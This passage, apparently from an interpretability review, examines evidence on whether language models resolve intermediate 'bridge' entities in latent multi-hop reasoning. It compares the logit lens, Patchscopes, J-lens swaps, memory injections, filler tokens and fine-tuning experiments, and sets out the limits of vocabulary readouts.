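| Llama 3 70B | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 63% |

Back-patching at the last token instead corrected 36–62% of errors, so the model often has what it needs to answer correctly but fails to use it in a single pass.

The evidence that models fail because they resolve the first hop too late is weaker. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, and in Llama 2 7B it appeared only 0.2 layers later. Back-patching worked best in Pythia 6.9B, which had no delay on average, while Llama 3 8B had the longest delay but one of the lower correction rates.

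The criterion for correction was also lenient. An error counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs. The right answer was already decodable at the last token in 33–65% of the failures, so in some cases any disturbance that weakened the wrong answer might have been enough for the model to output the right one. It would help to know how often the same search produces some other plausible answer. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a method of analysis, since in practice one wouldn't know in advance which layers to choose.

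### Can the answer appear before the bridge?

If a model works through the hops in order, each bridge should become decodable before whatever depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using the same Patchscopes procedure as Biran and colleagues. They looked at MQuAKE questions with two to four hops where the model got both the full question and all the single facts right.

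On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became decodable at the last token before the first bridge became decodable at the subject, the entity that the question starts from. The average layers were 4.24 for the answer and 5.61 for the bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On two-hop questions, the bridge came first as expected, at layer 4.61 on average, and the answer came at layer 10.11, which would explain why earlier studies missed the effect.

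Among the questions where both entities were decodable, the answer appeared at a strictly earlier layer than the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Average layers don't show how often this happens. In GPT-J, even with four hops, the average order was still the expected one, with the first bridge at layer 5.37 and the answer at 9.47.

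Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending the recall-and-extract account of single facts, in which early layers collect facts about an entity and later attention selects one. In their version, recall happens at every position and depends on the whole context up to that point. The last token can attend to the entire question, so early layers there can recall likely answers directly, before the model has resolved the bridges. Deeper attention layers then select from what the model has recalled. The probability of an answer is a sum over routes:

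P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

One route goes through each bridge in turn, and another goes straight to the answer. On this view, the sequence that Biran and colleagues found is just the most likely route in two-hop questions, and back-patching helps because it puts more information into the early layers, where the model can use it for recall. Both accounts predict that back-patching will correct errors, so its success doesn't favour either.

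An intervention by Liu and colleagues gives the direct route some support. They added noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting activations and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. The early states at the end of the question therefore seem to matter less in Llama 3, the model with the clear inversion.

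### The state or the decoder's guess?

An answer at layer 4 is surprisingly early, because in the same four-hop questions the subject's name became decodable at the subject's position only at layer 4.37. The model seems unlikely to have followed four links from an entity it had barely put together from its tokens.

Some of these answers from Patchscopes may be accidental. An early state gives the describing run little information to use, and Liu and colleagues note that the output can then be random text that happens to mention a common entity such as a country or city. Searching for the earliest layer that produces the answer makes this problem worse. If unrelated text named the right answer with a probability of 20% at each layer, the first match would come at the fifth layer on average (1 / 0.2), whatever the hidden states contained. Random text is much more likely to name a particular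 country than a particular novelist, so the order in which two entities appear may partly reflect how common they are.

The descriptive prompt can also suggest answers. Biran et al. and Liu et al. used a version that begins with an entry for Syria. In their study of shortcuts, Yang et al. replaced this entry with one about the video game StarCraft, because a country in the prompt could bias a test that looks for countries.

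To remove noise, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the question. Selecting these across the whole dataset shrank the gap between answer and bridge on Llama 3's four-hop questions from 1.4 layers to 0.2, while selecting them separately for each question left a gap of 0.8. The inversion remained under both filters, but a filter based on similarity to the question would also keep a plausible guess. For example, if the question asks about a country's capital, a description of some capital city is on topic whether or not it came from the hidden state.

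A better check would be to change only the subject of the question. If the early description still gives the old answer, it didn't depend on the subject. If it changes to match the new subject, the state carries information about the answer. Even then, the order of the readouts wouldn't prove that the model skipped the bridge, which might be present in a form that Patchscopes can't turn into a name.

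### Latent steps and filler tokens

All of these models must complete every hop within the layers of a single pass over the question. Some newer set-ups give a model extra positions to work in without producing readable reasoning. Latent chain-of-thought models, for example, use a series of vectors in place of written steps.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small model of this kind with three layers and six latent steps. It learned to imitate the hidden states of a version that wrote its working out. The task was arithmetic, in which each state is

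s_t = s_{t−1} × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

and s₁ is the first input. For inputs 3, 4 and 5, the bridge s₂ is 13 and the answer s₃ is 16, the remainder when 66 is divided by 50. The logit lens showed the bridge at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 36% and 71%.

The model relied on some of the six more than others. When Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and then restored the original hidden state at one position, accuracy recovered by about 80% at the first latent step and 70% at the second, but not at all at later steps, although the bridge was readable there too. Attention instead carried the last input straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the bridge.

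With three hops, both bridges were readable. From four hops on, the lens reliably showed only the last one or two, possibly because the answer often doesn't depend on the earlier ones. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous state is lost. With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying by an allowed input never loses information, so the answer still depends on every earlier step. In that setting, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and even the last bridge was no longer readable. A missing bridge can therefore mean either that the model compressed the problem or that it failed to solve it.

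Much larger models can use extra positions without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or a sequence of numbers, between the question and the answer. One of their two-hop questions was which letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. Filler raised accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2, which has a trillion. The paper also cites work by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Newer models can combine more facts without writing out the steps than the tests from 2024 might suggest, at least when given extra positions.

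The intermediate results appear in the hidden states at the filler dots. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the failure was in the addition. A Jacobian lens detected each value most often at the same layer and position as the logit lens did.

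These values also affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that shared one number and differed in the other, and copied the stored attention information at the filler positions from the first question's run to the second's. With 50 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 88th place to 18th in the second run. Copying just the 12 positions where the lens had found the differing number produced 93% of that shift, and the other 41 positions had little effect.

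They also tried to recover the hidden steps without knowing what to look for. They subtracted the average across questions from the lens's scores, added up the results over the filler positions and the second half of the layers, and ranked the tokens. The city or element was among the top two word tokens for 67% of the letter questions that DeepSeek answered correctly. When they gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had it guess what the tokens were about, its first two guesses included the right name 93% of the time.

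Some of that gain comes from the second model's own knowledge. On the addition task, it identified both numbers in 82% of DeepSeek's cases. After Brauer and colleagues replaced the two numbers in the list with random ones, it still identified both original numbers in 39% of cases, presumably because it could work out an atomic number from an element's name.

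## Does the model use the middle step that the readout shows?

A model whose hidden states show the bridge entity may have reached the answer another way. To test this, researchers can replace only the bridge and check whether the answer changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

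### Swapping the spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in a hidden state and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" and "ant" with this method at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

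The swap is more informative than deleting "spider" because it should produce a particular wrong answer, whereas a damaged model could give any wrong answer. But six is a natural second guess for the number of legs on a small creature, so one example proves little. The researchers therefore ran 50 two-hop prompts and chose each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, some of the gap between Haiku and the others could be chance (the 95% intervals are roughly 40–67% for Haiku and 56–81% for the other two).

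The bridges in these prompts were all single tokens. The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has a vector for the fragment "tch" but none for the whole name "Tchaikovsky". On a separate set of prompts, swaps worked much less often when the bridge had several tokens. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for whole words from the model's hidden states just before it outputs them. With these vectors, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

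### Could the bridge vector already contain the answer?

The swap might work only because the J-lens vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the vector for "6". The swap would then write part of the new answer directly into the hidden state, and the model wouldn't need to look anything up.

Suppose the spider vector is s + 0.2v₈ and the ant vector is t + 0.2v₆, where v₈ and v₆ are the vectors for the numbers 8 and 6, and s, t, v₈ and v₆ are all at right angles to each other. Suppose also that a hidden state contains ten times the spider vector.

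| Swap | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| None | 10s + 2v₈ |
| Spider for ant | 10t + 2v₆ |
| 8 for 6 | 10s + 2v₆ |

Both swaps change the number part in the same way. If only that part mattered, they would be equally effective in any given layer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, using only the successful trials. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In the layers between, replacing the animal changed the answer but replacing the number did not. We would expect this if later layers look up the number of legs from the animal.

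*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers a subtler alternative, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne derives a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and separately works out that the answer should be a capital city. Frenchness plus "capital" gives Paris, and Frenchness plus "country" gives France. The readout would show France, and swapping France for China would change the answer, but the model would never have gone from the country to its capital. It would just have added Frenchness and "capital" together, much as Pythia adds separate contributions when it recalls single facts.

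The reviewer thinks a shared direction is an unlikely explanation. If France and Paris shared a direction for Frenchness, swapping either one should work about equally well at the same depth, and in Sonnet 4.5 it doesn't. In the reviewer's Qwen replication, though, swapping the answer had a stronger effect than swapping the middle step, so a shared direction may explain some easy questions in that model. It explains the spider example poorly, because the number 8 isn't distinctive of spiders in the way that Paris is distinctive of France.

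The reviewer found another swap experiment particularly compelling. The model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose again. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these words between the two prompts changed the model's choice from A to B after a happy outcome and from B to A after a sad one. "Switch" has no general resemblance to "B", so overlapping vectors are unlikely to explain the result.

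A rhyming couplet gave similar evidence. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line, which it ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which it had not targeted, as one would expect if the model chooses its words to lead up to a planned rhyme.

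### How much of the effect runs through J-space?

J-lens vectors are directions that affect the output, so we would expect changing them to change answers. The model might also hold the bridge in some other form that matters just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each bridge without using the lens. For example, for China they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the bridges. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from at most 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

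| What they swapped, on 90 two-hop prompts | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the separately built vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the bridge's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part explained only about 10–15% of the variance of these vectors but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of each vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the new bridge into J-space.

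That row needs some care, because the procedure holds fixed the coordinates for up to 25 words as well as the bridge's name. If the words for China included "Beijing", the procedure would also hold back the new answer when the question was about capitals, however the model reached it. Averaging over different questions should make this less common. The gap between 61% and 28% doesn't depend on the procedure.

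A broader intervention removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. It left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely dropped. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that written steps replace hidden ones, though removing ten vectors at a time can't show which of them the model needed.

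Claude can usually answer all these prompts, so the results show that it often uses the bridge when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds on two-hop questions in general. The researchers also didn't control what Claude had read in training. But if Claude had only memorised a direct link from "spins webs" to "8", changing the spider to an ant should not produce "6".

### One vector, several questions

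If the hidden state holds a general-purpose representation of France, the same swap should work for any question about the country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the hidden state on prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. This shows whether different lookups read the same vector. It doesn't test an inferred bridge, because the prompt names France.

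The full test used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and twelve ordered pairs of words to swap, for 192 trials in total. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. A general association with France could explain some of the successes, such as those on the capital and the language, but hardly those on the continent, because Europe isn't distinctively French.

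The swap failed mostly when the original word's vector was only weakly present in the hidden state. The vectors were strongest for countries, where the swap worked best, and weakest for number words, where it worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or it represents them in directions that don't match the vectors for single number tokens. The swap results are consistent with both explanations, so a failure on number words doesn't mean that the model has no reusable representation of the number.

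Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the tests on Qwen3.6-27B. Swaps like France-to-China worked in 42% of 192 trials, close to the original rate. A version of the two-hop test worked on 52% of prompts, although the model answered only 63% correctly before any swap. These rates show that the interventions carry over to an open model, but they don't establish whether the bridge acts before the answer there, the question that gave the reviewer's replication trouble.

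Removing a concept had a weaker effect than swapping it. When Wang and Reid deleted only the vector for the word that a question was about, Qwen kept 72% of its correct answers. Deleting an unrelated word's vector changed none of them. The vector evidently matters, but the model often has enough information to answer correctly without it.

Wang and Reid also tested Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. Deleting the concept during the second run alone changed none of the correct answers. Swapping it during that run worked in only 21% of trials, compared with 38% when it was swapped in the second, third and fourth runs. In the failed swaps, the new answer rose in the rankings at first, then fell back as later runs restored the old one. A model may therefore use a concept and still answer correctly after the concept is deleted, because it can work it out again from the prompt.

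### A chain of sums

When a problem has more than one hidden step, the order in which the steps appear is another test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing out any working. The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. In the J-lens, all three rose together at first, then separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 21 reached first place, 42 followed about 8 percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached first place only in the final layers.

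The researchers read 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only two readings. Patching hidden states affected the calculation at the same depths, which is causal evidence for the order. According to the review, the patching worked with number vectors estimated without the J-lens, by averaging differences between hidden states, so the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens. The order may not hold in all models, though, because the reviewer could not reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen.

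### Adding a missing bridge

If a model fails because it hasn't found the bridge, supplying it should help. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, tried this on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. To add a phrase such as "The Great Barrier Reef", they took the unembedding row w_i of each of its tokens and added

τ(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_q)

to the output of one attention layer, where τ sets the strength. This is the logit lens in reverse, since it turns words into a vector instead of a vector into words. The table gives some of their examples from GPT-2 Small.

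| Prompt | Added phrase | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The God of Thunder is the son of | Thor | Odin | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| The first president to be assassinated succeeded in abolishing | Abraham Lincoln | slavery | 30.5% | 63.1% |
| The founder of Microsoft was born in the city of | Bill Gates | Seattle | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| The highest peak in the world is located in the | Mount Everest | Himalayan | 3.4% | 22.6% |

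On 106 handwritten prompts, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 45% in the small model and 68% in the large one, at the best combination of layer and strength. On 1,000 automatically generated prompts, it rose by 424% and 204%, respectively. These are relative increases in probability, so they don't measure how many wrong answers became right. In the small model, the right answers to the generated prompts had an average probability of 0.086%, which a 424% increase raises to less than 0.5%.

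On the generated prompts, the small model seems to have lacked most of the second facts, so a missing bridge probably wasn't the main problem. Even when the prompt named the bridge, the model gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.07%. On the handwritten prompts, naming the bridge raised the average from 8.7% to 15.7%, so an injection had more room to help.

As a control, Sakarvadia and colleagues added common words instead. These mostly lowered the probability slightly, and none helped as much as the right phrase. But "Abraham Lincoln," unlike the common words, is strongly associated with slavery, so adding it could promote "slavery" directly, without a second lookup. A stronger test would add a different president and check whether the model names something he abolished or achieved. The J-lens swaps include this kind of control, so they are better evidence that models use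 the bridge.

### Teaching a model both facts

Models often fail to combine two facts even when they can recall each separately. Tests with ordinary facts can't easily explain why, because nobody knows exactly how the model learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore taught models facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city).

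They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, and the two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a random city from the test.

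The models may have found the bridge too late to look up the second fact, as Biran and colleagues suggested for ordinary questions, but that probably doesn't fully explain their failure. If it did, and facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be about 50%. Llama also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24.

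They then trained Llama to make the bridge readable. An extra training term rewarded the model when the logit lens at layer 10 showed "Hay" at the end of the phrase describing Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on the new questions in the test, so the experiment can't show whether a readable bridge would have been enough.

### Output form and input form

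Balesni and colleagues conjecture that the bridge has the wrong form for the second lookup. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce a hidden state that leads it to output "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to look up the birthplace using the hidden state it computes when "Hay" appears in the input. These two states need not be alike. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model outputs "Hay" and then processes it as input.

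Vocabulary readouts detect words in a form close to the model's output. If the conjecture is right, they could show a bridge that the model can't use for the next lookup. But the swaps in Claude show that later layers can use a bridge in output form, at least for familiar facts.

Familiar facts also made a difference in the fine-tuning experiments. In a second set-up, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on facts it had already learned about the language, such as who created it. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps.

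That is well below 65%, but it is strong evidence of two-step recall, since no earlier text could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. (Some names may have given hints, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen for a person born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname.) The conjecture doesn't easily explain this success, because fine-tuning taught the first fact as an output here too.

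Llama also answered some questions correctly when both new facts had appeared in the same training document. In that case, it could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, so the result isn't clear evidence of two steps. Fine-tuning on a few hundred invented facts also differs from pretraining, where most facts appear in many contexts. The complete failure with two new facts is therefore weak evidence of how often deployed models combine facts learned in pretraining.

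### Practice with the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled all of a model's training. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The model saw every fact on its own, but it saw two-hop questions built from only some of them, called the practised facts here; the rest are unpractised. The table shows how the model did on new two-hop questions.

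| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The second fact made the difference. The logit lens showed the bridge entity (the middle step) at the first relation's position by layer 5. The answer rose at the second relation's position only after that.

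To test whether the upper layers used this bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 state with one for the same entity, taken from a different single fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more often after this replacement, and its accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. Replacing the state with noise made the answers wrong. In this model, the upper layers use the bridge that the readout shows.

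The model fails on an unpractised second fact because training never required its upper layers to look that fact up. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into output. A single linear map from the layer-5 state to the final state did this conversion almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are used to find the bridge, so the upper layers must do the second lookup.

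Two fixes support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained the upper layers on unpractised single facts, giving them hidden states for the entity and the relation instead of the words. This substantially improved two-hop accuracy without extra two-hop questions. In the other, they built a model that runs the same four layers twice, so the second pass can use anything learned in the first. This model succeeded on all four kinds of question. Back-patching, which sends a hidden state through earlier layers again, may help for a similar reason.

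This account could also explain the fine-tuning results. When Balesni and colleagues taught Llama both facts, neither had appeared in a two-hop question, as in the last row of the table. When the second fact came from pretraining, Llama may already have been trained to use it in a second step, as in the second row. Training the second facts into later layers would not have been enough, because those layers still learned to look them up from the written name. This is only a guess, because nobody checked Llama's pretraining data for examples of that use.

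An experiment with a small transformer trained on symbols shows that a model can learn both facts and still fail for this reason. It doesn't show how often larger models fail this way. They train on far more varied text, which may train them to use many facts as the second step, and the entities in the experiment had no names that could offer shortcuts.

### When both facts are in the prompt

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied when models learn to combine facts in ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most on a trillion tokens of web text. Each test prompt listed three people's birth years, then three more people, each described as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of" without writing out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years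 would score 33.3%.

When the prompt stated a birth year directly and included no background text, every model repeated the year at least 99% of the time. On the two-step version, nearly all models scored within 5 percentage points of the one-third expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage after 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model that combined the two statements on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 50% (0.25 + 0.75/3), so even these transformers may rarely have combined them.

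The prompt states both facts, so this test measures whether a model can combine facts it has just read, not whether it can recall them from its weights. Attention can reach both statements directly, and the second lookup needn't depend on what a particular layer has stored. The results therefore don't show how large a model must be before it can do two-hop recall.

Training matters as well as size. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some two-hop questions about invented people when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt, among facts about ten other couples, though guessing among the eleven cities would be right about 9% of the time. It had much more training than Allen-Zhu's models, including instruction tuning, which they lacked. Allen-Zhu suggests adding simple two-hop examples well before pretraining reaches a trillion tokens, so that a model's hidden states develop to support reasoning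 while it is still learning facts.

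## What can a vocabulary readout miss or misstate?

When swapping two words in a hidden state changes the answer accordingly, the model is using what the readout shows. In other experiments, the readout omits information the model clearly has, or shows a word that makes no difference to the task.

### Line breaks without numbers

A model continuing a text with a fixed line width needs some estimate of how many characters the current line already has. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages of this kind and asked it to continue the text, state a line's character count, or give the first letter of that count. They also swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The table shows one passage.

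| Task | Positions with a number among the top three words | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | A line break at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across 11 passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. When the model continued the text, the J-lens missed information that the model must have had in some form to break the lines correctly. The swap adds little evidence in that case, because exchanging the amounts of two vectors hardly changes a state that contains almost none of either.

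A test of grammar gave similar results. One passage stopped just before an adjective, and the model correctly predicted "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Whether a property appears in the readout can therefore depend on the question, even when the model tracks the property either way.

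### "Spanish" in a Spanish passage

The model also may not use everything the readout shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages without naming the language, and replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with another language's. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the Spanish vector with the French one.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
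| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch language? (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or infer something from it. It had little effect when the model had to continue the passage or notice the foreign sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of these tasks.

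The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the passage's hidden states still carried their original information. The experiment therefore shows that the model could continue in Spanish without "Spanish" at those tokens, but not whether the same word matters within the passage.

A word's role can also change with depth. In another test, a sentence hinted at France through croissants and the Louvre, and the model was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector between 75% and 92% of depth made "France" less likely in both tasks. The vector seems to help the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and produce it in the later ones.

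### Words in several pieces

The logit lens and the J-lens can show only fragments of a word that has several tokens. When the bridge in a two-hop question was "photosynthesis", the J-lens could show at best "phot". A reader can guess the word from that fragment, but not from one like "un", which could begin hundreds of words.

Models seem to join the pieces of a split word early. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. (The usual lens uses the unembedding matrix, which is better suited to finding the next word than the current one.) By layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. When words contained typing errors, the model recovered the correctly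 spelled word about 40% of the time.

Words that are normally several tokens long have no single embedding to compare a hidden state with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes with a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. The model did so 64% of the time with states from layers 5 to 7, and 77% of the words worked from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no entry for the other 23% in its internal vocabulary, but the prompt may have failed to elicit them. Even a successful repetition doesn't establish that the state holds a single word, because it might hold a list of the word's pieces.

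A separate test supports the idea that the model recognises whole words. Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple classifier distinguished these from real words with up to 89% accuracy using the last token's state, but only 61% using the second-to-last token's.

The process appears to have two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces. Feed-forward layers then add a vector for the whole word. To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked for the capitals. Removing the feed-forward outputs that read as the country's name, about 5% of the layers, cut accuracy from 88% to 41%. Removing the same number of outputs at random cut it only to 74%, so the model relies on the country-name outputs to answer.

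Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, copied activations between matched prompts and located both steps earlier still, in layer 1 of the same model. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, sometimes by way of the pieces in between, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece's own embedding. If this is right, the vocabulary comparison, which worked well only from layer 8, detects the word long after the model has begun to assemble it.

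*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, information about individual tokens disappears in early layers at the last token of long words and names. A lens limited to single tokens could therefore miss both those tokens and the word or name they form.

One solution is to use vectors for whole words, like those in the Tchaikovsky swap. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens has about 12,700 of them. For each word w, Claude writes passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The vector is

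t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average hidden state at the end of those passages, μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway.

On 126 two-hop prompts, the J-lens found the bridge much less often when its name had several tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every name length. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of the bridge. It also repeatedly showed a few irrelevant words, which the researchers had to filter out.

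Even with a complete vocabulary, a readout of "dog", "man" and "bites" wouldn't show who bit whom. The words also may not stand for separate thoughts. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With lists of 80 related words, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout within the first few items. Gurnee and colleagues think the model represents the shared category through many word vectors at once. "Whale" in such a readout is weak evidence that the model is considering whales in particular.

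### Detecting a concept without naming it

A model can also detect things that have no obvious name. Gurnee and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder features, including one that responds to the variable in a loop that counts down and another that responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. The J-lens words for these features are unrelated to what activates them. At most about 15% of features in any layer aligned closely with a small set of words, excluding features that mainly produce the next token.

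In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) measured how many signals in a purpose-built model detect something specific and how many can be named. The model's feed-forward layers combine signals that each lie between 0 and 1, and training pushes each signal to be clearly on or off. By the paper's measure, 78% of these signals were selective detectors, meaning they responded decisively to particular contexts. Only about half could be matched to a category of words through their effect on the output, even with a tuned lens. The unmatched signals tended to be abstract.

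Some of this gap is expected, because the words a unit promotes can differ from the ones it responds to. A unit that detects comparative adjectives might promote "than", much as a neuron can respond to France and promote Paris.

### Computing away from the answer

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) examines why much of a model's computation happens in directions that don't point towards its answer. Oskin trained 12-layer models similar to the smallest GPT-2. For each vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, Oskin computed the logit-lens scores for all 50,257 tokens and measured the angle between these scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the vector favours the same tokens as the final output, and 90° means the two sets of scores are unrelated.

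Attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° at every layer. Feed-forward outputs were near 85° for most of the model and fell to about 55° at the end. On average, the final prediction ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 onward, but at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer.

The proposed reason is that attention averages information from several positions. If that information included each position's next-word prediction, the average would blur them together. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10° towards the output directions. The prediction error rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the two rotations did almost equal damage (a ratio of 1.05). This is good evidence that averaging causes the harm, at least for small rotations in small models.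 At 40° the ratio fell to 16, because any rotation that large damages the model.

A vector can be readable through the logit lens even when its angle to the eventual answer's logits is near 90°. For example, a vector that promotes "France" could be at right angles to logits that favour "Paris", and the lens would still show "France". The angles show that attention's additions mostly don't favour the eventual answer, but they can't show how much of the remaining content corresponds to vocabulary tokens.

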